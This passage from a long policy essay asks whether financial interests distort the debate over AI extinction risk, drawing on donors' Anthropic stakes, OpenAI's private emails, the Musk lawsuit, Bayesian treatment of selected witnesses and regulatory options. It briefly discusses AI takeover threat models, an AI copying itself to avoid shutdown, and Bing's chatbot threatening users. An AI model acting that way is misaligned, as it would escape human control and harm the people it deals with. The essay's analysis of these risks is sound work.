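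These shares give their owners a reason to want Anthropic to succeed, but not a straightforward reason to spread fear of extinction. If the public became frightened enough to demand a ban on superintelligence, Anthropic would lose most of its value. An investor who wanted to protect the shares would fund the milder view that AI is dangerous but careful companies can manage it with help from outside evaluators. Elmore's complaint fits this pattern, as does the worry of former OpenAI employee Daniel Kokotajlo that many people in AI safety are "too cozy with AI companies" to propose anything that would really hurt them. The donors' investments are therefore a better reason to suspect them of muting the most drastic warnings than of exaggerating the danger.

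Moskovitz has taken some steps to remove the conflict. Jacobine (2026), in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*, quotes a *New York Times* report that he and Tuna moved their Anthropic stake, now worth billions, into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit from selling it. On the day the shares began trading, he said that Anthropic and its competitors should "slow down and stop racing", which an investor trying to raise the share price would not say. But the nonprofit, which the couple's spokesman wouldn't name, will have more to give away if Anthropic does well, so donors who care about what their money can achieve still have a reason to want the company to succeed.

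Much more money of this kind may be coming. Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares in the company, worth $112 billion at the IPO price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). If they spent 1 percent of that on extinction risk, it would about match Weiss-Blatt's $1 billion figure. Many employees will also be rich enough to make large donations, though most can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027. The pledges aren't legally binding, and much of the money may go to global health or animal welfare.

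Berger says Coefficient is "definitely not the Anthropic Foundation", and most of its grant money has so far come from Facebook shares. If AI shares replace them, groups that check AI companies will depend on money from those companies' shareholders. TNW adds that a crash in AI shares would cut the budget for outside scrutiny just when it might be needed most. Karnofsky has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the nonprofits that might review the company's safety claims.

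Those nonprofits have prepared for this to different degrees. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives, and people it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, and as of March 2026 the Center for AI Safety had no published policy on donations from those companies' employees. Researchers could test the donors' influence by recording each group's current views on extinction risk and a pause. In a few years, they could check whether the groups that took the money had changed their positions more than those that refused it.

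## Do experts' views follow their money?

Some prominent people in the dispute have stated their views publicly for many years, so outsiders can check whether they held those views before they had money at stake. Leaks and lawsuits have also revealed what a few of them wrote in private. If money shaped what they tell the public, their positions should have shifted when their financial interests did, or their private statements should contradict their public ones.

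### Which came first, the view or the company?

Alexander argues that the heads of AI companies gave "the exact same warnings" before they had companies to promote. The evidence he cites is a meeting on October 27, 2013, at which five people debated the strategy of Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). One was Dario Amodei, then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, according to MIRI's summary (2014). Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed yet.

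Open Philanthropy's edited transcript, *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, runs to 62 pages, so Amodei clearly took the subject seriously, but he mostly argued the less worried side. When Yudkowsky described an AI that learns to please people by making them smile and ends up covering the universe with smiley faces, Amodei called it "a very strangely written AI". He suspected that many potentially world-ending systems would misunderstand the world too badly to be a threat. He also said that while people are only asking an AI questions, "we always have the ability to just shut it off". In Field's 2025 survey, experts who knew the safety research tended to reject a similar claim about switching off AI.

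Amodei was therefore interested in the danger before he had money at stake, but his present level of alarm probably came later. Thirteen years of AI progress could explain the change, and so could a career among worried colleagues. In July 2017, while working at OpenAI on a two-person safety team with Christiano, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race between developers and hoped to make them cooperate. That was nine years before he asked the industry to slow down together, so he didn't invent his main policy idea to protect Anthropic's lead.

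Holden Karnofsky, then co-head of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was also at the 2013 meeting. He thought the hardest safety problems should wait until better AI tools could help solve them. Within a few years he was building Open Philanthropy's AI risk program. He was giving money away at the time, so the usual suspicion that a grant changed someone's mind doesn't apply to him.

The table sets early statements by five people on both sides next to the work they were doing when they made them.

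| Person | Early position | Work at the time | Later position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | 2013: debates superintelligence risk, mostly on the less worried side | Biophysics researcher | Runs Anthropic and warns of catastrophe |
| Altman | February 2015: calls superhuman AI probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence | Head of Y Combinator, which funds startups | Runs OpenAI and played down extinction in 2023 and 2024 |
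| Zuckerberg | 2014 (reported): asks Musk to tone down his warnings | Runs Facebook | Runs Meta and said in 2024 that the next year's systems posed no such risk |
| LeCun | 2014 (reported): Zuckerberg brings him in for support at the same meeting | Facebook researcher | Runs AMI Labs and isn't worried |
| Ng | March 2015: compares fear of evil AI to fear of overpopulation on Mars | Chief scientist at Baidu, a Chinese search company | Invests in AI startups and calls the warnings science fiction |

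The account of the 2014 meeting comes from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers*. According to Obsolete, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would do harm with their sudden push into AI. Two years later, an interviewer asked him whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, and he answered "more hysterical".

The table makes the skeptics look worse than it should, because all three were working for companies developing AI when they took their earliest positions listed here. People who worry about superintelligence have a reason to write about it unprompted, while people who don't worry have no reason to bring it up until others do. By 2014, when others were bringing it up, most leading AI researchers were already working for technology companies or being courted by them. Ng may have thought the idea silly for twenty years before he made his joke about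 Mars. Working at Baidu also doesn't seem to have determined his view, since Amodei was working there at the time too.

Altman's record is more revealing because his emphasis changed as his interests did. In June 2015 he said that AI would probably end the world, but that "in the meantime, there'll be great companies". He signed the extinction statement in May 2023. That November, when OpenAI was worth tens of billions of dollars, he said, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct". In an essay in September 2024, the only specific downside of AI he named was disruption to jobs. The next month, Amodei published a long essay about how well things could go, partly to answer his reputation as a "doomer".

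Obsolete attributes this softening to pressure from investors, lawyers and regulators, but acknowledges that the two men may have changed their minds. Either way, they talked less about extinction as their companies grew, which is the opposite of what the advertising theory predicts. But the change didn't last, and by September 2026, when Anthropic was about to sell shares, both men were supporting a slowdown.

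### What does a costly departure prove?

Hinton left Google in 2023 and began warning about extinction. Alexander lists him among experts with no tie to a major AI company, but Google had employed him for a decade. That tie makes his case interesting, because he turned against a technology that had made him rich and famous. But he was 75, so he gave up less by leaving than someone in mid-career would have.

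Two younger researchers risked more. When Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company, even though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone at about 80 percent. Jacob Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he resigned in September 2026. Axios notes that other researchers who resigned over safety, particularly those from Google, had worked at their companies for years and presumably kept their stock. Coxon still has OpenAI shares, but they are no reason to doubt him, since accusing OpenAI of gambling with everyone's lives would be unlikely to raise their value.

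These sacrifices are good evidence that the people who made them believe what they say. They are much weaker evidence of what everyone else in the companies believes, because the same number of resignations is consistent with very different levels of worry. If 30 people resign in protest from companies with 10,000 employees, perhaps only those 30 were worried. Or perhaps 3,000 were worried and one in a hundred left, while the rest stayed for the money or because they thought they could do more good inside.

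Employees can speak out without resigning. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes how Hubinger publicly agreed with Coxon while still working at Anthropic. His statement is weaker evidence of sincerity than a resignation, because he kept his job and his shares.

Resignations can provide this kind of evidence for only one side. A researcher who thinks AI extinction is a fantasy has no reason to give up a fortune to say so. The closest equivalent would be someone who quit Anthropic and gave up their shares in protest at warnings they considered exaggerated, and no prominent example has emerged. Judging the two sides by their sacrifices will therefore make the concerned side look more sincere, even if both sides believe what they say.

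People who leave may also gain something. Kokotajlo started a nonprofit that warns about AI, so he now needs donors who share his concern. Coxon reached an audience that few researchers have. Neither reward seems to make up financially for losing shares worth millions, but influence matters to people who believe they are trying to prevent a catastrophe. Alexander presents these departures as evidence against a corporate plot, but he isn't neutral either, because he helped Kokotajlo write a widely read forecast about AI.

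### What do the private records show?

Most of the private material that has become public is about OpenAI. It includes emails from the company's early years, text messages and a journal that emerged in Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and memos that *The New Yorker* described in April 2026. This material gives little support to the idea that the founders faked the fear they expressed in public.

On May 25, 2015, Altman wrote to Musk that humanity could "almost definitely not" be stopped from developing AI, and that it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. That November he proposed that OpenAI's bylaws require the board's consent before it released any technology that might endanger humanity, in an email that OpenAI (2024) later published. Both emails are consistent with what he said in public that year. Musk's private messages also match his speeches. When Altman complained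 to him in February 2023 about Musk's public attacks, Musk apologized for being hurtful but added that "the fate of civilization is at stake", according to Fortune (2026).

But a private email can still be a sales pitch. Musk was already known for fearing AI, and Altman wanted his support, so he had a reason to sound worried, though he had published his own warning three months earlier. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, sent Musk a plan that would require "large amounts of capital". He predicted that robotics would be "completely solved" within three years, and that his team would completely solve AI's vulnerability to deliberately misleading images by the end of August. Neither happened on time. Sutskever may have believed all this, but he was writing to OpenAI's main donor.

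The emails do show one clear difference between OpenAI's private reasoning and its public image. In early 2016, its founders were giving interviews in favor of sharing AI openly. After a correspondent warned Musk that this could be dangerous, Sutskever replied privately that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building powerful AI. He wrote that sharing everything was still the right strategy for the time being "for recruitment purposes". OpenAI didn't hide the idea completely, since two months later Greg Brockman, another cofounder, drafted an answer for *Wired* magazine saying that it might eventually be better not to share a dangerous technology. But the founders privately took the danger more seriously than their public enthusiasm for openness implied. If the mirror charge were right, we would expect them to have taken it less seriously.

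OpenAI's founders were willing to exaggerate other things, such as their funding. Before the launch, Musk wanted to announce $1 billion to avoid "sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever others didn't give. He put in $38 million during the first years, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. The emails about the launch discuss salaries, openness and winning public support, but nobody in them suggests frightening people to attract staff or money.

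Much of the private anxiety was also about who would control AGI. In 2017 Sutskever and Brockman told Musk that his terms could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. People who expected AGI to be harmless or unimportant would have had less reason to fight over control of it, but they could have feared a dictator without fearing extinction.

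*The New Yorker*'s investigation is mainly about Altman's honesty. It describes memos by Sutskever, Amodei and others that, according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026), amount to "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations". If the allegations are true, they are a reason to give less weight to anything Altman says about extinction, whether alarming or reassuring. Alexander quotes another passage, about a 2017 presentation in which Page Hedley, an adviser Amodei had hired, suggested that AI laboratories form a coalition to avoid a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley recalls that Brockman kept returning to the questions "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" This is one participant's memory. It suggests that Brockman cared more about winning than about the coalition, but it doesn't establish that he thought the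 danger was imaginary.

### What the trial left out

Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, tried in Oakland in spring 2026, might have tested what the founders really believed about extinction, but the judge told the lawyers not to get "sidetracked" by questions about AI's dangers, according to SecurityWeek. The trial was about whether Altman and Brockman had betrayed OpenAI's nonprofit mission. Bloomberg Government's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) reported that no conclusive document had emerged even on that question after two weeks of testimony. An advisory jury sided with OpenAI, and the judge dismissed Musk's claims.

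Musk testified at the trial that running an AI company for profit "creates some safety risk", and agreed that his own company, xAI, has the same problem. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that xAI's new owner, SpaceX, was preparing to sell shares at the time. Musk had nothing to gain from this answer, so it is probably sincere. But he had founded xAI for profit anyway, so sincere concern about the risk may do little to restrain someone.

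Before the trial, a lawyer opposing Musk objected to evidence from Stuart Russell, Musk's expert witness on AI. Russell put the risk at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years, or about 10 to 26 percent in total. The lawyer argued that the estimate had no scientific basis and might make jurors fear for their families, according to Local News Matters. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar objection to all such estimates. But the lawyer was trying to win the case, so the objection doesn't show what the client believes.

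Both sides in the lawsuit chose which documents to publicize. OpenAI accused Musk of cherry-picking from Brockman's private journal, but OpenAI also chose to release emails that helped its own case. Selection is less of a problem with the tobacco papers, because the 1998 settlements made public millions of pages that neither side had picked to help its case.

### Which way do the mismatches run?

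Tobacco and oil executives had private evidence of harms that they disputed in public. The closest known parallel in AI is Larry Page, Google's cofounder. Several sources told journalists that Page privately accepts that AI could kill everyone, but dismisses efforts to prevent it as "speciesist" and regards superintelligence as "just the next step in evolution". If they are right, Page doesn't seem to mind the outcome, so he isn't hiding a fear. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has also acknowledged the danger publicly, telling CBS in 2023 that one downside of AI was that humanity might lose control of it.

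If Coxon is right that executives tone down their fears in the press, that would be a second mismatch in the same direction. An anonymous employee of a leading AI company told Obsolete that they had discussed the subject privately with "basically everyone relevant" and that the concern was usually genuine. Nothing published so far shows an executive warning the public about extinction while privately dismissing it. This is modest evidence against the most cynical form of the mirror charge.

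There are almost no private statements from the skeptics to compare with their public ones. In Metz's account of the 2014 meeting, Zuckerberg had a commercial motive, but what he reportedly told Musk in private agrees with what he later said in public. Nvidia's Jensen Huang told *The New Yorker* in 2023 that he had never once worried about AI. In the same profile, he acknowledged concerns about "doomsday AIs" and insisted that no AI should learn without a person involved. But both statements were public, and someone can support a precaution without being frightened. Outsiders therefore know far less about whether the skeptics are sincere than about whether the people who warn of the risk are.

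### Sincere people with convenient conclusions

Even complete sincerity wouldn't prove that money has no influence. People tend to find arguments more convincing when the conclusion suits them, usually without noticing. Altman's May 2015 email could be an example. He may have sincerely feared AI, but he concluded from that fear that somebody like him should build it first, which suited his wish to start a laboratory. Money may have affected his response to the danger more than his belief in it.

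Coxon described something similar at Anthropic, telling Axios that there sometimes seems to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which can help justify pushing ahead. Skepticism can be convenient too, because a researcher who has spent a lifetime on neural networks can continue with a clear conscience by concluding that they are harmless. But Hinton and LeCun both had that incentive, and only LeCun reached that conclusion.

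Companies also choose people for their beliefs. When OpenAI was planning its launch, Brockman wanted a message that would appeal to researchers, "or at least the subset we want to hire". In 2017 Amodei said of his colleagues there, "We all think about AGI", and added that they considered safety important. If a company recruits people who already share its beliefs, their agreement is sincere, but it isn't independent confirmation of those beliefs.

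The people in the table are also a poor sample. Reporters preserved their statements because they were famous or became so, and would have been less likely to quote a researcher with a mild opinion in 2015. Even two executives at the same company can differ. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about AGI arriving, weeks after its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, signed the extinction statement.

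A survey could separate influence from selection much better if it covered the same few hundred ordinary researchers every two years and recorded their employers, grants and shares. If those who joined Anthropic became more worried than similar colleagues who stayed at universities, or those who joined Nvidia became less worried, their new employers would be a likely cause.

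## How should policymakers treat a dispute they cannot diagnose?

A government may have to act on extinction risk long before anyone knows whether money has distorted the dispute, and it can err in either direction. If officials mistake amplified doubt for a real disagreement, they will tend to wait for researchers to settle it, and a company that profits from the delay can prolong it just by keeping the argument going. Elicitation's *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* shows how much harm a delay can do. Around 1961, toxicologists at the chemical company DuPont linked PFAS, the "forever chemicals", to enlarged livers in rats. The company suppressed the evidence, and by the time public research caught up decades later, the chemicals were in food packaging, water supplies and people's blood.

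If officials instead mistake honest doubt for a campaign to amplify doubt, they stop listening to people who may be right. Even the tobacco companies made some criticisms that improved the government's assessment of secondhand smoke. Researchers with good objections to an AI law may also keep quiet if they expect colleagues to take them for lobbyists, and officials then don't hear from the people most likely to notice the law's mistakes.

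Governments have also overreacted to new technology. Kapoor and Narayanan's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how the US government once feared that encryption software would help criminals. The government restricted its export, proposed back doors into private messages and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer. Courts and later officials reversed the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking.

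Officials can make the same mistakes about fear, by mistaking a publicity campaign for the opinion of the whole field or by dismissing a sincere warning as marketing. A legislature can repeal a bad law but can't reverse an extinction, which is a reason for caution only if the warning deserves some weight.

### How much should a warning change a policymaker's mind?

Suppose a senator thinks there is a 10 percent chance that a new AI system is dangerous, and a researcher comes to testify. He would warn about 90 percent of dangerous systems, but also about 30 percent of safe ones. Out of 1,000 systems like this one, 100 would be dangerous and he would warn about 90 of them. The other 900 would be safe and he would warn about 270. So 90 of his 360 warnings would be correct, and hearing one should raise the senator's estimate to 25 percent. Bayes' rule gives the same answer directly:

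(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.3) = 0.25

Suppose a campaign group chose a witness because it knew he would give a warning. The senator would then hear a warning in all 1,000 cases, and only 100 of the warnings would be correct, so her estimate should stay at 10 percent. Ten witnesses picked the same way should also leave it at 10 percent. Ten warnings from unselected researchers who had formed their views independently would raise it above 99.9 percent. Real researchers read the same papers, so they are never that independent, but a lobbyist still gains a great deal if the senator mistakes a hand-picked panel for an unselected one.

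Reassurance works the same way. This researcher would call 10 percent of dangerous systems safe, and 70 percent of safe ones. If nobody picked him, his reassurance should lower the senator's estimate from 10 percent to about 1.6 percent. If a chipmaker picked him because he would be reassuring, she should stay at 10 percent. She shouldn't raise her estimate on the suspicion that the company has something to hide, because a company would pay for reassurance about a safe product too.

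Usually the senator won't know who picked her witnesses. If she thinks there is an even chance that a campaign picked the researcher, then after his warning she should put the probability that the danger is real at about 14 percent. If ten witnesses all warn her, and she thinks there is an even chance that a campaign picked the whole panel, she should put it at only 13 percent. Ten unselected witnesses would all warn about a real danger only 35 percent of the time, so their unanimity is a sign that someone picked them.

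This discount applies only to a witness's conclusion. A test result or internal memo that the senator can check for herself is worth just as much from a hand-picked witness as from a neutral one. Nobody knows what the 0.9 and 0.3 would be for a real researcher, so the example is mainly useful for showing what to ask. A committee could ask all its witnesses who proposed them, and could fill some seats by drawing names at random from researchers who publish at major AI conferences.

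### Does the diagnosis change the decision?

Suppose officials think the skeptics are probably right, but suspect that money may have made them look more convincing than they are. They give 90 percent weight to an estimate of 0.1 percent and 10 percent weight to an estimate of 20 percent, which are close to the two sides' medians in the Forecasting Research Institute's debate. The weighted average is

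0.9 × 0.1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.09%

This is about twenty times the skeptics' estimate. The average would fall below 1 percent only if the officials gave the higher estimate less than about 4.5 percent of the weight. Even the skeptics in that debate tended to think a 1 percent risk was high. If officials agree, it hardly matters whether they are 60 or 90 percent confident in the skeptics, and finding out who paid whom may not change what they should do.

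A weakness of this method is that the highest estimates have the most influence on the average. If the concerned side raised its estimate from 20 to 80 percent, the average would rise to about 8 percent. If the skeptics cut theirs from 0.1 percent to one in a million, it would fall only from 2.09 to 2.00 percent. Someone could therefore amplify fear just by finding a respectable person with a very high estimate.

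In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor compare some reasoning about extinction to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of God's existence justifies belief because the penalty for being wrong is infinite. If the loss from extinction includes everyone who might ever have lived, almost any probability above zero makes AI the top priority. They also point out that a common scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to a forecaster who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens. An unsure forecaster therefore has a reason to report a number near the top of their range.

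Another way of averaging reduces this problem but lets skeptics gain by exaggerating instead. *Dissolving AI Risk* favors the geometric mean of the odds, which amounts to averaging their logarithms, though it grants that there is a reasonable case for simple averages. With the same weights, this method gives about 0.17 percent, and raising the high estimate to 80 percent moves it only to 0.23 percent. But if the skeptics say one in a million, the average falls by a factor of about 500, and if they say zero, as LeCun does, the average is zero whatever the other estimates are.

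The simple average seems better for officials who believe that one side is right but don't know which. They can limit the reward for exaggeration by giving less weight to estimates that nobody can explain. They also can't choose a policy from the average alone. A 2 percent risk can justify a cheap precaution that might not help. To justify a worldwide halt to AI development, officials would need a good argument that it would work and much more confidence in the estimate, so the diagnosis matters most for expensive measures.

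American regulators had a similar problem with chemicals. By the early 1980s, agencies were producing very different risk estimates from the same studies because they made different assumptions about low doses. In 1983 the National Academies advised them, in a report known as the Red Book, to separate assessing a risk from deciding how much of it to accept. For AI, a scientific body could publish estimates along with the assumptions behind them, and elected officials could then say openly how much risk they were accepting.

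The Red Book made disagreements clearer without ending them. Elicitation warns that "whoever controls the default assumptions controls the conclusions". In 2025 President Trump told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation adds some risk of cancer, and his order cited no supporting evidence.

### Is a demand for evidence a delaying tactic?

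Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell argue in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that officials who insist on strong evidence before they regulate AI will find it harder to get that evidence, because companies decide what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in February 2023, the company patched it but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before it exploded on its tenth.

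Casper and his coauthors also distrust the demand for more evidence because the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used it to delay regulation. They print three quotations with the subjects removed and invite readers to guess which are about AI. The quotations come from a doctor who testified to Congress about tobacco in 1965, a 1990 paper against climate action, and a 2024 letter in which members of Congress opposed California's SB 1047. They sound alike, but an honest person who thought the evidence was thin would use the same words, so the resemblance shows little about the letter's motives. The doctor's demand was unreasonable because the Surgeon General had reported the year before that smoking causes lung cancer.

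Their main proposal doesn't depend on anyone's motives. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers can do with AI systems, from process regulation, which governs how developers go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. Thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone the ban, but it is a reason to require the label sooner, because the label produces information.

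They list 15 such process measures for AI, including registration of the most advanced models, independent risk assessments, documented shutdown procedures, protection for whistleblowers and incident reports. By their count in February 2025, the European Union had fully adopted nine, and Britain and the United States one each.

They answer the objection that this would burden companies by noting that the largest developers had already promised to do some of the most demanding things on the list. They answer fears of a slippery slope toward stricter laws by saying that such laws would follow only if the new information persuaded lawmakers, which seems right.

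Documentation rules could also help diagnose the dispute. Casper and his coauthors quote legal advice that warns companies against putting dangers in writing, because an opposing lawyer could use the documents in court. A company that follows this advice will never have files as revealing as the tobacco industry's. A legal duty to write risk assessments would create some of the private record that outsiders now lack.

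One article that Casper and his coauthors criticize is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, written in 2024 by Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, who wanted a high standard of evidence for policies that are hard to reverse. Casper and his coauthors found that five of the 17 had company ties that the article didn't disclose. One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and the other four had cofounded AI or data companies. A note later added to the article disclosed that several authors had unlisted affiliations, but not what those affiliations were.

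In 2025 Bommasani and a larger group, including all five of those researchers and Narayanan, set out a more specific program. They disclosed several company ties and acknowledged that industries had used calls for evidence to justify inaction. In their view, experts' predictions differ so much because the evidence for loss of control is only partial, and governments should respond by producing more evidence. They recommended testing before release, public disclosure of safety practices, monitoring after release, and legal protection for outsiders who break a model's safeguards in good faith to study it.

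Most of this overlaps with Casper's list, so the two camps are closer than their papers' titles suggest. They differ more over how to judge a risk. Bommasani's group wants officials to focus on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds beyond what existing tools such as search engines already make possible. This is a sensible test of whether a chatbot helps someone build a bioweapon. It is much less helpful for loss of control, because a search engine can't take over anything and so provides no useful comparison.

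The group also recommends if-then rules, which governments already use in economic and disaster policy. People who disagree about whether AI will soon be able to copy itself and avoid shutdown can agree now on what the government will do if testers find that it can. A sponsor who only wanted delay would then find it harder to invent a new objection once the result came in. However, someone could also refuse to sign in good faith because the trigger was badly chosen.

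### Can resilience suit both outcomes?

Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that governments should adopt policies that fit a range of risk estimates and help "even if the risk is negligible". The first reader to comment asked whether such policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high. A good test of a policy is whether it would help in both cases.

In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan recommend resilience, a society's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it. They contrast it with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of most people's hands and gives no protection if that fails. Nuclear nonproliferation works partly because a bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI has no equivalent, and they estimate that freely available models are only months behind the best ones.

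Resilience adds many smaller barriers. Companies that make synthetic biological materials can screen their orders, and governments can pay security experts to find flaws in the software of hospitals and power grids. These measures help whether or not the attacker uses AI. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government is bad at this kind of work, which needs money from Congress and cooperation among many agencies, and takes longer than issuing an executive order against one company. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) finds that critical infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can guard against the risks, so the need for resilience may be growing.

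But their essay is mostly about people misusing AI, and resilience to misuse may not help much against a takeover. Screening orders for biological materials, for example, would do little to stop the kind of takeover Christiano fears. Some resilience measures even rely on AI remaining under human control. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) lists such measures as one of four categories of the pair's earlier proposals.

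People who worry about AI takeover make their own case for resilience. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) describes it as a "foundational, albeit overlooked, path" to reducing existential risk. The idea is to preserve the physical and institutional conditions that would let people contain an AI however capable it became, and to help society survive the containment. For example, a government that had to shut down large computer networks to contain an AI would hesitate less if its hospitals could work without them.

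Resilience also has funders with a stake in the debate. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has promised $25 billion for "societal resilience". Kapoor and Narayanan consider it an advantage that resilience, unlike limits on what companies can release, doesn't impose costs on those companies. A suspicious observer could say that AI companies like resilience because it draws attention away from their products, just as research on exercise does for soda companies. That wouldn't make better hospital security a bad idea, but officials should notice if a company offers to pay for resilience instead of accepting rules.

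In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) want a broad portfolio of defenses that centers on resilience and includes alignment, and they don't propose such a trade. They also plan to measure progress toward AI that improves itself, to give society an early warning. Someone who expects a takeover should want that measurement at least as much as Kapoor and his colleagues do.

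### Who should disclose what?

In July 2026 the philosophers of science Craig Callender and Cailin O'Connor published an open letter asking philosophy journals to make authors disclose conflicts of interest. O'Connor had earlier helped build the model of a propagandist who shares only convenient studies. In *Time for Philosophy's COI Policies to Grow Up*, O'Connor and Callender (2026) explain that big technology companies now pay for a lot of research on AI ethics, while philosophy has almost no norms for disclosing it. About 170 people had signed the letter when they wrote. At least one journal, Philosophy of Science, already requires a declaration from every author under its *Publishing ethics* policy.

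The letter excerpted in Leiter Reports' *An open letter calling for disclosures of conflicts of interest* (2026) calls for disclosure of jobs, grants and investments, as well as unpaid consulting, free access to data or AI models, and close personal relationships with a company's employees. Access matters a great deal in research on AI risk because an evaluator that refuses company money may still need companies' permission to test their models, which they can withdraw.

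Such rules would be much less useful for the extinction dispute if they covered only companies. O'Connor and Callender list Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) and the Koch, Mellon and Templeton foundations among the private funders for which philosophy never developed proper rules. A researcher who writes that extinction risk is high should disclose a grant from Coefficient Giving, just as one who writes that the risk is negligible should disclose consulting work for Nvidia.

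The philosopher Victor Kumar accepts disclosure but thinks the letter concentrates on the smaller problem. In Open Questions' *Philosophy's Alignment Problem*, he argues that most philosophical work on AI is already hostile to the technology, because journals prefer criticism and grants go to people who find ethical problems. He also argues that the Mellon Foundation steers research more than Google does, and he fears that disclosure will lead to bans on work with industry funding. He discloses at the end that a Templeton grant supported the essay.

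Callender answered that a biased minority can still be influential. He pointed out that public and nonprofit funders paid for most of the research linking tobacco to lung cancer, and that a handful of contrarians had a massive effect on climate politics. He said the letter asks only for "transparency, not disassociation", though he thinks some cases, such as tobacco money in public health, warrant more than transparency.

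Others worried about the burden. The philosopher Patrick Lin, who signed, asked whether researchers would have to report every conference trip someone else paid for. He also noted that the journal *Science* asks authors to disclose relevant political, religious or ideological beliefs. Such a rule would be odd for papers on extinction risk, because the belief to be disclosed is often the paper's conclusion. Another commenter suggested a register that researchers keep up to date and refer to in each paper, which would at least save them from repeatedly filling in the same form.

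Disclosure rules don't work well unless someone checks. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's research blog names more than a thousand people who received its grants or fellowships, but that only 472 papers by independent academics acknowledge its funding. Some authors disclosed money from a company and still declared that they had no competing interests. Bak-Coleman and colleagues propose a database that journals share, penalties as severe as retraction, and repeated prompts to authors, reviewers and editors. They also want technology journalists to ask scientists routinely about industry funding. Kumar thinks a correction may be enough, rather than a retraction.

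The journalists' question may matter most here, because journal rules don't cover the open letters, Senate statements and videos where much of the argument about extinction takes place. A disclosure also won't show whether a sponsor picked a witness who already agreed or changed the witness's mind. This makes little difference to the senator, because if the witness would have said the same thing whatever the truth was, she learns nothing from his conclusion either way.

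### Which measures fit which diagnosis?

| Measure | If the dispute is genuine | If money amplifies one side |
|---|---|---|
| Research on cruxes | Can narrow the disagreement | Helps less, because a sponsor can dispute the results |
| Disclosure of company and donor money | Adds paperwork and changes little | Helps people discount hand-picked witnesses |
| Regular surveys of researchers | Show how large each side is | Show which view gets more attention than its share |
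| If-then rules | Let the two sides agree on a response in advance | Make it harder to keep changing the objection |
| Incident reports, outside tests and whistleblower protection | Give both sides new evidence | Reduce companies' control over what becomes public |
| Resilience | Helps against misuse, less against takeover | Does the same, but a sponsor may offer it in place of rules |
| Binding limits on AI development | Depend on which error would be worse | Look too weakly supported if money amplifies doubt, and too well supported if it amplifies fear |

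Research on cruxes helps mainly if the dispute is genuine, and disclosure helps mainly if doubt is being amplified. The next four measures are useful either way, so officials can start on them without a diagnosis. Kapoor and Narayanan list transparency, audits and legal protection for safety research among the measures both camps accept, but as of May 2026 they had yet to see concrete federal action on any of them.

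Binding limits are different, because the diagnosis could change whether they are justified. But postponing them is also a decision, since most of the measures that suit every diagnosis work by producing information, which takes time, and none would by itself stop a company from building a superintelligence. Someone who expects AI to spread over decades can reasonably begin with those measures and wait for the results. Taking Christiano's three-year forecast seriously would mean putting the if-then rules first, with triggers that testers could check within months and limits that took effect without further debate.
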